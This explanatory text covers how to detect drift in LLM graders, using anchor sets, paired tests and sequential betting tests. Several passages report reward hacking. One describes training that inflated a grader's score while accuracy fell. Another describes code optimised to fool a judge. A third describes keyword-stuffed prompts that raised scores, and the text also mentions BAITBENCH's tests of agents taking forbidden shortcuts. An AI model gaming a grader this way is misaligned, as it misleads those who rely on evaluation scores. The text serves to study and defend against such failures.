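A provider can replace a model without changing its name. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) notes that several of the model identifiers it used were aliases that allow this. The study compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same student essays. The two models in every pair differed in severity, by as much as 133 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. One model also became unavailable during the study, so another reason to store individual verdicts is that a team may be unable to rerun an old grader.

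New versions can change scores in several ways. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write a grader's score for an output x as

score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the grader's assessment of x on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight of each criterion, b is an offset, and g converts the result to the scoring scale. If only b changes, all the scores shift in the same direction and recalibration can undo the shift. If the relative weights in w change, some outputs change rank, and the team has to score them again. If g becomes nearly flat, good and bad outputs get the same score, and the team should stop using the grader.

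Zhang and Yang tested three open-weight models and their successors on proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5, mostly because of a change in offset. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. None of the 252 replies they checked had a parsing error, and the model's explanations discussed the particular content of each proposal, so someone who read a few would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

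Editing the prompt can also change scores a lot. Li kept the same Gemini model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when undecided between two. On a set of summaries, the average overall score fell by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 26% of the summaries kept the same score. The old and new scores still correlated at 0.84, so the ranking of the summaries changed much less than the scores did.

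Parsing code can misread a verdict that the model got right. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models give in when users push back, the first run produced 190 "correct" verdicts, 10 "retracted" and no "incorrect". Having no incorrect answers was impossible for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had read some of its wrong answers. Their code had searched each verdict for the word CORRECT, which is also part of INCORRECT. They had saved the answers, so they only needed to grade them again.

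Length limits can remove text that the grader needs. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, the grading code cut reference answers at 300 characters and models' answers at 500. When the researchers removed these limits and regraded the 449 affected rows, 52 verdicts changed, 33 to incorrect and 19 to correct. These changes largely cancelled out, so the share marked correct across all 4,128 graded rows changed by only a third of a percentage point. A limit can also cut off the grader's own reasoning, as happened to one grader in 63.3% of 2,000 replies in *Retrieved but not ranked*, and the replies still parsed.

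Some graders refuse to judge sensitive material. In tests of a small Portuguese-language model, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that Claude refused to score two of six safety questions regardless of the answer. The safety average therefore covered only four questions, which nobody noticed at first. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a fixed version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to judge 34 of 800 responses, which a native speaker then labelled by hand. In an initial experiment for *AfriGuard* (2026), up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked. None of these studies tracked refusals over time, but refusals could rise suddenly if a provider tightened its safety filters.

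### When the changed grader is right

A grader can improve and still lose agreement if the frozen labels contain errors that the old version shared. Zhang and Yang show that a shift in scores can be an improvement. The old Qwen scored sound proposals too low, and the old Gemma scored flawed ones too high. In the new versions, the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed proposals grew from 1.88 to 3.17 standard deviations for Qwen and from 1.00 to 3.92 for Gemma. Reviewers had verified the defect labels on these proposals. If the labels had repeated the old graders' mistakes, the same improvements would have lowered agreement.

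Blind adjudication of the changed verdicts can settle whether the grader or the labels are at fault:

1. List every item on which the grader's verdict changed.
2. Mix in a random sample of items on which it did not.
3. Ask qualified people who did not label these items before to apply the rubric, without seeing the frozen labels or either verdict.
4. Compare their labels with the frozen ones.

In the example, the grader lost 14 matches and gained 4, so 18 verdicts changed. If the adjudicators uphold the frozen label on 12 of the 14 lost matches and on all 4 gained ones, the grader has got worse. If they instead reject the frozen label on 11 of the 14 lost matches, correcting those labels raises the new grader's matches from 172 to 183 and lowers the old grader's from 182 to 171. The apparent fall of five points then becomes a gain of six.

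The unchanged items show how common label errors are in general. The old and new graders both matched the frozen label on 168 responses. If adjudicators reject 2 of 40 labels drawn from these, about eight of the 168 are probably wrong, and both graders made the same errors.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a similar design to compare two graders, its own JEV and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers took 990 items from three benchmarks. Without seeing the benchmarks' labels, they adjudicated every item that either grader got wrong according to those labels, along with a control sample that both got right. On JudgeBench, one of the three, the human annotator sided with GPT-6 on 57 of the 69 items where the graders disagreed, and with JEV on only one. GPT-6's lead there therefore reflected better judgement, and was if anything larger than the benchmark's labels indicated.

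Adjudication is less convincing when the graders' verdicts help set the new labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people first relabelled disputed examples of hallucination independently. They then looked at the original labels and two models' predictions together. If they still disagreed, the final label was the majority vote among the original label, the two people's labels and the two models' predictions. The models could therefore help decide the labels that the study used to measure their accuracy.

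### Why agreement can fall on new outputs

An anchor set gradually stops resembling what the evaluated system produces, so teams also have people label a fresh sample of current outputs. Agreement on a fresh sample can fall even if the grader hasn't changed, because the outputs and labels are both different.

Agreement can fall because the outputs have become harder to judge. In the earlier sampling example, agreement would fall from 94% to 90% if provocative prompts grew from a tenth of traffic to a half.

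The choice of items can have a much larger effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether AI agents take forbidden shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its two graders agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human label on only 19 of 25 usable cases (76%). The researchers chose difficult cases for people to label, especially ones on which the graders disagreed, and they warn that the result isn't an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Comparing it with an earlier rate from a random sample would suggest a decline that might not exist.

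A shift in the base rate can also change the agreement rate and kappa while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, as the earlier tables showed.

Agreement may fall because the original rate was too high. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on a grader that researchers adjusted on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. A team that had treated 80% as its baseline would have seen a drop of 28 points without any change in the grader.

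Agreement may also fall because the human raters have changed what they are looking for. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs also helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria seem to depend on the outputs people have seen, so a team can't write them all down in advance.

Suppose raters at first accept medical advice that doesn't warn about side effects, but start marking it as harmful after reading several hundred such answers. The grader still follows the old rubric, so agreement falls on the fresh sample but not on the anchor set, whose labels date from before the change. The team can test for this by having current raters relabel some anchor items, mixed in with new ones. If the new labels differ from the original ones in a consistent direction, the raters' criteria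 have probably changed.

The team must then decide which criteria it wants. If it prefers the new ones, it should update the rubric, relabel the anchor set and measure a new baseline. Li qualifies the formal argument in the same way. When the standard has changed, the anchor set still correctly shows that the grader disagrees with the old labels, but this is weaker evidence that the grader has drifted.

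### Outputs optimised against the grader

Outputs can also change because developers use the grader's score to improve them, either by training a model on the score or by repeatedly editing a prompt to raise it. Both methods can favour outputs that exploit the grader's mistakes.

This can leave the agreement rate unchanged while making the grader much less useful. In the 200-response example, suppose training turns 24 of the 30 harmful responses the grader catches into harmless ones that it passes, but doesn't change the 10 it misses. There are still 18 mismatches, so agreement is still 91%. But the grader now catches only 6 of 16 harmful responses, so its sensitivity has fallen from 75% to 37.5%, and kappa has dropped from 0.71 to 0.35. On the old anchor set, the same grader would still have a sensitivity of 75%.

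*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model on school-level mathematics problems. The reward was a score from 1 to 5 that a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave each answer. Without restraint on training, the score rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, even though the grader was shown the correct answer to every problem. The researchers largely prevented this with two methods that restrain training, and their preferred method also gave better final accuracy.

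*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a similar failure when a program selected code over several rounds. One task was to merge number intervals that touch or overlap. By the last round, the average evaluation score was 0.97 in one run and 0.96 in another, but true correctness had fallen to 0.667 in both. The winning code merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The grader had correctly described what the faulty line did, then cited that line as the reason for a perfect score. The visible tests also missed the error, because none contained a case where the faulty and correct versions differ.

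Optimisation doesn't always have this effect. On a second task in the same study, reading durations from text, many candidates scored well despite being wrong, but all the code was correct by the last round. Two other tasks showed no divergence.

The exploit can also be in the wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimiser that found a grader gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimiser then changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those keywords. The scores rose, although the passage added nothing to the explanations.

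### A recheck with 21 responses

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked models to write code that predicts, for example, a child's risk of harm if the authorities do not intervene. Past interventions affect the recorded outcomes, so the code has to account for those interventions. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the responses on five measures, including assumption reporting, which is whether a response names an assumption that its method needs.

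The researchers validated the grader on responses from older models, then checked it again with the same rubric on responses from newer models. The table gives the new results for assumption reporting, with Wilson intervals added.

| Sample | Matches with the author's label | Agreement | 95% interval | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sample from five newer models | 98 of 105 | 93% | 87% to 97% | 0.87 |
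| Deliberately hard cases | 40 of 45 | 89% | 77% to 95% | 0.83 |
| Additional responses from Sonnet 5.5 | 18 of 21 | 86% | 65% to 95% | 0.67 |

The figures fall from row to row, but they don't show a decline over time. The second sample consists of unusual methods and difficult scoring cases, so lower agreement is expected. The researchers added the third because Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 after they had collected the others, which included responses from Sonnet 5.

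The Sonnet 5.5 sample is also too small to establish a fall. The core sample has 21 responses from each of five models, and the grader matched the author on an average of 19.6 of them per model. The Sonnet 5.5 result is fewer than two matches below that average. A grader whose true agreement rate was still 93% would match 18 or fewer of 21 about one time in six. A team would need about 250 responses in each of two independent samples to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 93% to 86%.

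Kappa appears to fall further, from 0.87 to 0.67, but a rough interval for the second figure is about 0.3 to 1. About a quarter of the fall comes from higher chance agreement in the smaller sample. The lowest agreement rate for Sonnet 5.5 across the five measures was 16 of 21, for whether a response claims to estimate the intended quantity. Even that would happen about one time in nine if the grader's true agreement rate were the same as in the core sample.

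Comparing the new results with the first validation is harder still, because both the responses and the way of counting matches had changed. The first validation's four groups add up to 137 matches out of 144, or 95%, but those counts include only responses that were eligible for assumption scoring. The newer counts also include cases in which the author and the grader agreed that a response was not eligible. To find out whether the grader itself had changed, the researchers would need to grade the first set of responses again and apply the original counting rule.

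The earlier example of a grader that called all 105 responses faithful comes from another measure, whether a response accurately describes its own code. The grader matched the author's labels on 102 responses but missed all three inaccurate descriptions, so kappa was zero, compared with 0.84 for older Claude models on the child-welfare task. Three cases are too few to show how often the grader misses such errors, so Zhang and Coston looked at the types of disagreement as well as kappa before deciding to keep the grader.

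The study mainly measures whether the code estimates the right quantity. On that measure, the grader agreed with the author on 104 of 105 core responses, all 45 hard cases and all 21 responses from Sonnet 5.5. Agreement was weaker on what the responses say about their methods.

### Reading the anchor set and the fresh sample together

A team with both kinds of labelled data can rule out more explanations than a team with only one. In the table, "fallen" means fallen by more than chance would explain.

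| | Fresh sample steady | Fresh sample fallen |
|---|---|---|
| **Anchor set steady** | No sign of a change, although new errors may offset old ones | Current outputs are harder, have a different base rate or exploit the grader; raters have changed their criteria; or the original rate was too high |
| **Anchor set fallen** | The frozen labels are wrong or out of date, or the grader has got worse only on kinds of output that are now rare | The grader has probably changed in a way that affects current outputs |

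When both have fallen, the outputs may have changed as well as the grader. If the old version of the grader is still available, the team can use it to grade the fresh sample. If it agrees with people as often as it used to, the change in the grader explains the fall. If it also does badly, the new outputs or labels are at least partly responsible.

When agreement has fallen only on the anchor set, the team should adjudicate the changed verdicts before replacing the grader. New raters may agree with the new version of the grader because both apply a more recent standard.

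Steady agreement on the anchor set doesn't prove that the grader is unchanged. Suppose the grader in the example goes from 10 misses and 8 false alarms to 14 misses and 4 false alarms. It still matches people on 182 of 200 responses, but its sensitivity drops from 75% to 65%, and it now flags 15% of responses instead of 19%. In Sunkavalli's comparison of versions, agreement with human scores changed along with severity in four of the five pairs, so a team that watched only agreement might have missed the change in severity in the fifth.

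An unchanged grader may still fail on outputs unlike the anchors, as the optimisation example shows. A changed grader can fail on one kind of material and not another. When Zhang and Yang tested Mistral-Small 3.2 on 48 code reviews, it was more lenient than its predecessor but could still tell good work from bad. An anchor set of code reviews would not have revealed that the model would give nearly all research proposals the same score.

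A newer model may also have seen the anchor items during training, if they are public. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to name each paper's first author from the title alone, and it was right all 27 times it gave a name. This doesn't show that it had memorized whether the papers were accepted. But a grader that had memorized those decisions could match the frozen labels without applying the rubric, and its agreement on the anchor set would then be weak evidence of how well it judges outputs it has never seen.

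## Monitoring a grader with held-out labelled items

An anchor set can help explain a drop in agreement only if the team prepared it before agreement fell. Exam boards have monitored human markers with pre-scored answers for years, and much of their practice also applies to model graders.

### Pre-scored answers in educational testing

*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), a report for the exam regulator Ofqual, describes how four exam boards check their markers. Senior examiners first choose some students' answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. Software then mixes these answers, called seeds, into a marker's ordinary work, typically as about 5% of the total. The marker doesn't know which answers are seeds. If a mark is too far from the definitive one, the marker may get guidance or retraining, or may have to stop marking.

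The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US survey of school students, uses a method even closer to regrading an anchor set. According to *NAEP Scoring*, from NCES, the statistics agency responsible for the survey, current scorers rescore a pool of answers from an earlier assessment. They do this because NAEP compares students across years, and a change in the scorers' strictness could look like a change in the students' performance.

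The agency set its alarm rule in advance. According to NCES's *t statistics*, the scoring system divides the average difference between new and old scores by its standard error. If the result is outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, scoring stops until the trainer and supervisor have a plan to fix the problem. With many answers, about 15% of checks will fall outside this range even when nothing is wrong. Such a sensitive limit makes sense when a false alarm leads only to a discussion but a missed change could distort a national trend.

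NAEP also monitors agreement. Under the rules in NCES's *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency*, agreement on old answers to simple questions should be within 8 points of the previous assessment's figure, and kappa should be above 0.7. For questions with four to six score levels, agreement should be within 10 points and kappa above 0.6.

### The procedure for a model grader

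1. Draw the anchors from recent outputs of the system under evaluation, including enough of the rare class to measure sensitivity, as for a first validation.
2. Ask people to label the anchors independently and settle disagreements without seeing the grader's verdicts. Then freeze the outputs, the labels and the rubric.
3. Store the anchors separately from the items the team uses to write and adjust the grader's prompt.
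4. Run the grader on the anchors several times, exactly as in the real evaluation, and save every verdict as the baseline.
5. Write down the alarm rule, including the statistic, the limit and the number of planned checks.
6. Regrade the anchors on a schedule, and also after every change to the model version, prompt, settings or parsing code.
7. After an alarm, stop publishing scores from the grader until someone has found the cause.
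8. Regrade, correct or withdraw the scores issued since the last check that passed.

The baseline in step 4 needs a new run if the team used the grader's verdicts to choose the anchors. Suppose a grader flags 850 of 10,000 outputs. A second run also flags 850, but 200 of them are outputs that the first run passed, because of ordinary run-to-run variation. The team picks 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs from the first run. On average, about 24 of the flagged outputs lose their flag in the second run, and about 2 of the unflagged ones gain one. The number of flags drops from 100 to about 79, as if the grader had become more lenient. A new baseline run avoids this because random variation in the first run no longer affects the comparison.

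In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed that exact agreement and t-statistics can both mislead when educational testers select old answers by their old scores. They note that this also applies to automatic scoring engines. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) compared the usual analysis with one that accounts for this selection, and found that only the second was effective.

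Later runs should use the same method as the baseline. A majority vote over five runs is usually steadier than a single run, so if a team uses the vote as its baseline and then checks with single runs, agreement may fall only because the method changed. Saving the result of each of the five runs is more useful than saving only the vote. If they match 183, 181, 182, 182 and 180 of the 200 labels, a later single run that matches 180 is no reason for concern.

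Regrading is cheap enough to do often. Li puts the cost of one verdict from a strong grader at about $0.0016, so regrading 200 anchors would cost about 31 cents. The human labels, which cost about $8,300 in the earlier example, don't need to be paid for again until the anchors need replacing.

The schedule of checks determines how many published scores a failed check puts in doubt. If the grader passed on 1 September and failed on 1 October, any score from September could be wrong. If the team saved the outputs and verdicts, it can narrow this down by regrading a random sample from each week with the current grader and looking for when the old verdicts start to match the new ones as closely as two runs of the same grader normally do. The team can keep the scores from before that point.

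The safest way to correct scores issued after the change is to regrade the saved outputs with a repaired grader that has passed a new check on held-out labels. Testing companies have a similar practice for human raters. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* recommends rescoring answers graded by raters who did poorly on pre-scored ones. If a team can't regrade, it can label a random sample of the affected outputs and use those labels to correct the score, or it can withdraw the score. The team also needs to tell readers who have already used the score which dates are affected.

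### Why the same items reveal more than new ones

Suppose agreement falls from 182 of 200 responses to 170 of 200. If the two figures come from different sets of responses, the usual test for independent samples divides the fall by its standard error, using the combined agreement rate of 0.88:

z = (0.91 − 0.85) / √(0.88 × 0.12 × 2/200) ≈ 1.85

A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time, so the fall isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

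If both figures come from the same 200 responses, the team can compare the results one by one.

| | Matches the label now | Does not match now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matched at baseline** | 168 | 14 | 182 |
| **Did not match at baseline** | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| **Total** | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The 184 responses with unchanged results say nothing about whether the grader has become better or worse. If the grader hasn't changed, each of the other 16 is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 is then the same as for 16 tosses of a fair coin:

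p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.004

The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting zero, one and two gains, and the factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

The fall is the same size as before, but the evidence is much stronger because both runs graded the same responses. With two independent samples, one may contain harder responses by chance, and the test has to allow for that. The team would need about 480 labelled responses in each sample to get an equally small p-value from the same fall.

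A paired test still needs at least six changed results to reach significance at the 5% level, even if they all change in the same direction, since five give p = 0.06. The smallest fall in sensitivity it can detect is therefore 15 percentage points with 40 harmful anchors, or 6 points with 100. Teams should test harmful and harmless anchors separately for this reason, and include more harmful ones than a random sample would provide.

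### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

A test at the 5% level can raise a false alarm each time the team runs it. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, over 12 independent monthly checks, and 93% over 52 weekly ones. These figures are about right if each check uses a new sample, but too high if the checks reuse the same anchors, because those checks share a baseline and their results tend to move together. A grader that always returned identical verdicts would never cause a false alarm in the paired test.

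The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the planned checks. With 12 checks, a check raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.00417. The fall from 182 to 170 has a p-value of 0.00418, so it would narrowly fail to raise one. With daily checks for a year, an alarm would require at least 14 results to change, even if all changed in the same direction, so teams that check often need a better method.

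Li's June 2026 preprint shows how badly repeated testing can go wrong. It uses two datasets of 1,498 human-rated items each. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot responses with scores on five rubrics, such as helpfulness and correctness, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts with scores on four. In each simulated run, 1,200 items passed through an evaluation, and the grader rescored one randomly chosen anchor after every fifth item. Li ran each condition 60 times.

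One method was a rolling z-test, which Li calls the industry default. After every rescored anchor, it tests at the 5% level whether recent gaps between grader and human scores differ from the baseline. When nothing had changed, it still raised an alarm in 75% of HelpSteer2 runs and 67% of TL;DR runs. The simulated grader always gave an anchor the same score, so these alarms came only from which anchors happened to be in the window.

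### A test that allows constant checking

Li's alternative treats monitoring as a series of bets with play money. A simple version uses the example grader, which matched human labels 91% of the time at baseline. The team starts with one unit of money and, before each regrading, bets that the grader will disagree with the label. With a moderate stake, a disagreement multiplies the money by 1.91 and a match multiplies it by 0.91. If the grader hasn't changed, the average multiplier is

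0.09 × 1.91 + 0.91 × 0.91 = 1

The team can therefore expect to break even on the bet. If agreement has dropped to 85%, disagreements are common enough that the team's money typically grows by about 1.7% per regrading and passes 20 units after about 180 regradings.

Money can also grow by luck in a fair game, but the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise a player could stop at that point and come out ahead on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. Jean Ville proved this in 1939. The 5% limit on false alarms covers the whole sequence of bets, so the team can check the money after every regrading for as long as it likes without exceeding that limit.

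Li bets on the size of the gap between grader and human scores instead of on matches. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap is

g = (grader score − human score + 1) / 2

A bet that the grader has become stricter multiplies the money by 1 + λ(q₀ − g), and a bet that it has become more lenient multiplies it by 1 + λ(g − q₀), where q₀ is the baseline average of g and λ is the stake. The program sets each stake using only earlier results, because choosing it after seeing the result would make the bet unfair.

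On HelpSteer2, the monitor runs ten bets, one for each of the five rubrics in each of two directions. It raises an alarm when any bet reaches 100 units. Each bet has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is at most 10%.

Li tested this method on a real version change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new model was slightly more lenient on most rubrics, by up to about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. The table also includes Page–Hinkley, an older method that adds up deviations from the baseline. Li set the limit for Page–Hinkley using 60 separate runs without a change.

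| | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms when nothing changed** | | |
| Betting test | 3% | 3% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 3% |
| **Version change detected** | | |
| Betting test, 200 anchors, one regraded per 5 items | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Betting test, 150 anchors, one per 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| Betting test, 50 anchors, one per 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
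| Page–Hinkley, 200 anchors, one per 5 items | 8% | 40% |

The betting test raised few false alarms and was much better than Page–Hinkley at detecting this small change. Li's comparison of methods gives a detection rate of 97% on HelpSteer2 instead of 100%, apparently because it excludes early alarms, so two of the 60 detections were probably false alarms from before the change. With 200 anchors, the median delay was 498 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or about 100 to 110 regradings.

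The drop to 7% with 50 anchors is probably due more to how often the grader rescored them than to the number of anchors. After the change, each run had time for about 180 regradings at one per 5 items, but only 45 at one per 20. Li changed the size of the anchor set and the regrading rate together, so the results don't separate the two effects. A team with only 50 anchors might do much better by regrading them more often, although it would learn less about kinds of output that those 50 don't cover.

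Li collected each model's scores once and reused them, so the simulated grader had no run-to-run variation and its baseline had no error. Real graders can vary between runs. A baseline from one run of such a grader will be slightly off, which makes the bets slightly unfair and could eventually cause a false alarm. Averaging several baseline runs reduces this problem. The test also compares each gap with the average baseline gap instead of that anchor's own earlier gap, so it loses some of the advantage of using the same items.

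### Deciding whether the product or the grader has changed

When a chatbot's scores fall, the chatbot may have got worse or the grader may have become stricter. Li runs a second betting test on the product's own scores. A cheap model scores every item, the main grader scores about 30% of them, and an alarm sounds if scores fall on any combination of topic and rubric. A rule then combines the two alarms:

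- If the anchor alarm comes first, or no more than W items after the product alarm, the grader has changed.
- If the product alarm sounds and no anchor alarm follows within W items, the product has got worse.
- If neither alarm sounds, the rule reports no change.

The guard window, W, allows time for the anchors to set off the grader alarm, because a stricter grader also lowers the product's scores and can set off the product alarm first. A wider window delays the verdict that the product is at fault but doesn't raise the limit on false grader alarms.

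The version change was a weak test of this rule. A more lenient grader raises scores, and the product alarm goes off only when scores fall, so the rule was unlikely to attribute the change to the product. Li therefore also tested the stricter prompt described earlier, which lowered most scores. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, only the grader changed. In the other half, the product also got worse. The table shows how often the rule attributed the change to the product.

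| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 runs | 5 of 120 runs |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

With the widest window, the rule identified the grader as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and all 120 on TL;DR. (The paper's text gives 240 of 240 for TL;DR, but its table contains only 120 runs.) The stricter prompt lowered scores more on TL;DR, so the anchors triggered an alarm sooner there, after a median of 205 items compared with 370 on HelpSteer2.

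These counts treat "grader" as the right answer even when the product had also got worse. Li chose this because a product alarm based on a faulty grader is unreliable. The team still has to evaluate the product again after repairing the grader, or it may miss a real decline.

With too few regradings, the rule can lead a team to try to fix a product that hasn't changed. In another test, Li used 50 anchors, regraded one per 20 items with a window of 50, and lowered the grader's scores by 0.25 on average. When only the grader had changed, the rule wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 58 of 60 TL;DR runs. Before relying on the rule, a team can test it with a deliberately altered grader to see which alarm goes off first.

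When only the product got worse, the rule correctly identified this in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 56 of 60 TL;DR runs. It wrongly attributed the decline to the grader in two runs on each dataset and missed it in the rest.

### Errors that cancel out in the average

The betting test uses the average signed gap between grader and human scores, so it can fail to detect errors that increase equally in both directions. Suppose the example grader goes from 10 misses and 8 false flags to 20 misses and 18 false flags. It still flags two fewer responses than people do, so the average gap is unchanged, but agreement has fallen from 91% to 81% and sensitivity from 75% to 50%.

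Individual scores can change a lot while the average stays almost the same. In Li's data, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 fell by only 0.008 after the version change, but 30% of the items received a different score. A test of the average gap would have very little chance of detecting such a change on that rubric, although these changes don't prove that the new model agreed less with people.

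Teams should therefore also track agreement, as NAEP does by showing exact agreement beside the t statistic. A team that already uses the betting test can add a bet on mismatches, like the one in the simple example. For scores on a scale, it can bet that the absolute gap between grader and human scores has grown. Each extra bet slightly raises the alarm limit needed to keep the total risk of a false alarm the same. With 11 bets and a total risk of 10%, the limit is 110 units.

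Changes confined to one topic are also hard to detect. Li's anchor test combines all topics, so a grader that became stricter only on programming questions would barely move the average. Testing each topic separately would solve this, but it would leave fewer anchors for each test and require a higher limit. A compromise is to add separate tests for only the one or two topics where a grading error would do the most harm.

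### Fresh items and a limit based on human raters

Anchors can't reveal failures on kinds of output they don't contain. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) describes how Netflix instead monitors a grader with new items. The grader checks short messages that tell viewers why they might like a film or series. It rejects messages that fail any of three essential criteria, and its reasons guide the rewriting. Messages that still fail after three rewrites never reach viewers.

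Each week, people label about 300 new messages. The sample includes messages that passed at once, passed after a rewrite or never passed, and it favours newer titles, where the team expects problems first. At least three people rate each message, and the majority verdict becomes the reference label. Kong and colleagues then measure how many bad messages the grader rejects, how many good ones it passes, and how often it rejects a bad message for the same reason as the raters. They also score each rater against the majority label on the same measures. An alert sounds if, on any measure,

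grader's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

Suppose three raters match the majority label on 94%, 90% and 86% of messages. Their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so an alert set two standard deviations below the average triggers if the grader scores below 82%. In a week with harder messages, the raters will usually score lower and differ more, which lowers the limit. With a fixed limit, harder messages could trigger the alert even if the grader had not got worse relative to the raters.

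However, one careless rater could lower the limit enough to hide a serious decline in the grader. If the third rater matches only 70%, the average drops to 85%, the standard deviation rises to 13 points, and the alert sounds only below 59%. A lower bound that doesn't depend on the week's raters would prevent this. The comparison also favours the raters, because their votes help decide the majority label and the grader's vote does not.

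No alert went off during the five-week test, which involved tens of millions of Netflix members. The study therefore shows that a company can run this kind of monitoring on a large product, but not whether the limit would catch a faulty grader. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic response to an alert, which adjusts the grader's rubric and sends it to people for approval, has never run on the live product.

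The weekly reviews were useful even without an alert, because raters noticed problems that the agreement figures didn't capture. Some messages compared stand-up specials that had similar labels but very different cultural contexts, and others met every essential criterion but still read oddly. When such a problem recurs, the company's writing experts revise the guidelines, and the team adjusts the grader to match.

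Because all the weekly items are new, a fall in agreement wouldn't show by itself whether the grader or the messages had changed. Kong and colleagues also add the labelled items to the pool they use to adjust the grader. This doesn't affect that week's check, because the grader has already graded them, but it makes them unsuitable as anchors. A team could keep a random 30 of the 300 items out of the pool each week to use as anchors, and would have more than 200 after seven weeks. It should weight the anchors by each kind of message's real share of the output, since the weekly sample favours some kinds.

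### Leakage, ageing and replacement

Like any test items, anchors lose their value if the team uses them to adjust the prompt or to choose between prompts. Exam boards face a similar problem. Rhead and colleagues warn that examiners who get feedback on a seed may remember the right mark when they see it again, which makes their marking look more consistent than it is.

A model grader normally doesn't remember earlier requests, so the main risk is that the team will remember the held-out items (anchors) and tune the prompt to them. One safeguard is to give prompt developers only the pass or fail result of each check and have someone else hold the anchors. After an alarm, people have to read the mismatches to find the cause. They should then move those anchors, and any others they have read, to the tuning set and replace them. Agreement that rises on the anchors but not on fresh samples suggests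 that the grader has been fitted to the anchors.

Anchors also go out of date, because the product's outputs change and people's standards may change too. Li recommends periodic relabelling against the current standard but doesn't say how often. If fresh samples contain a growing share of a topic, language or format that the anchors lack, the set needs new items. The earlier test, in which current raters relabel a few anchors, shows when the labels are out of date.

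Some frozen labels will be wrong. Rhead and colleagues note that a definitive mark may be mistaken if most examiners give a different one. Similarly, a team can send an anchor to blind adjudication when several different graders give it a different label. The graders' verdicts alone don't justify changing the label, because graders can share errors.

Dropping the difficult anchors would be a mistake. Rhead and colleagues point out that removing seeds with high failure rates makes marking look better but weakens the check. If a team removed 10 of the 18 anchors that the example grader gets wrong, agreement would rise from 91% to 96% even though the grader had not improved. Very easy anchors also weaken the check, because a grader can get much worse and still match them all. The seeds with perfect agreement in the exam data may include blank answers, which any marker would score correctly.

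When a team replaces anchors, the old and new sets should overlap so that a change of items doesn't look like a change in the grader. Suppose the team replaces 50 of its 200 anchors every three months. On the day of the change, the same grader scores the 50 outgoing anchors, the 50 new ones and the 150 that stay. If it matches 46 of the outgoing labels and 42 of the new ones, agreement drops from 182 of 200 to 178. The grader hasn't changed, so 178 becomes the new baseline. At the next check, the team can use the paired test on all 200 current anchors and compare the 150 older ones with earlier checks. At the labelling cost used earlier, 50 new labels cost about $2,100.

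A team should never change the grader and the anchors at the same time. If it does and the old grader is no longer available, nobody can tell how much of the resulting difference comes from each change.

A slow decline can also go unnoticed if the team compares each check only with the last one. If a grader matches the human labels on two fewer items every three months, a paired test between consecutive checks will not detect the change. After two years the grader will have lost 16 matches, which would be unmistakable on a fixed set of items. The team should also compare each check with the original baseline. It can keep retired anchors and regrade them once a year, as long as their labels still reflect the current standard.

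If a rubric change forces the team to relabel the anchors, the team should also start a new series of agreement figures. When NCES changed how it scored NAEP's arts assessment in 2008, it similarly published no figure for consistency with earlier years.
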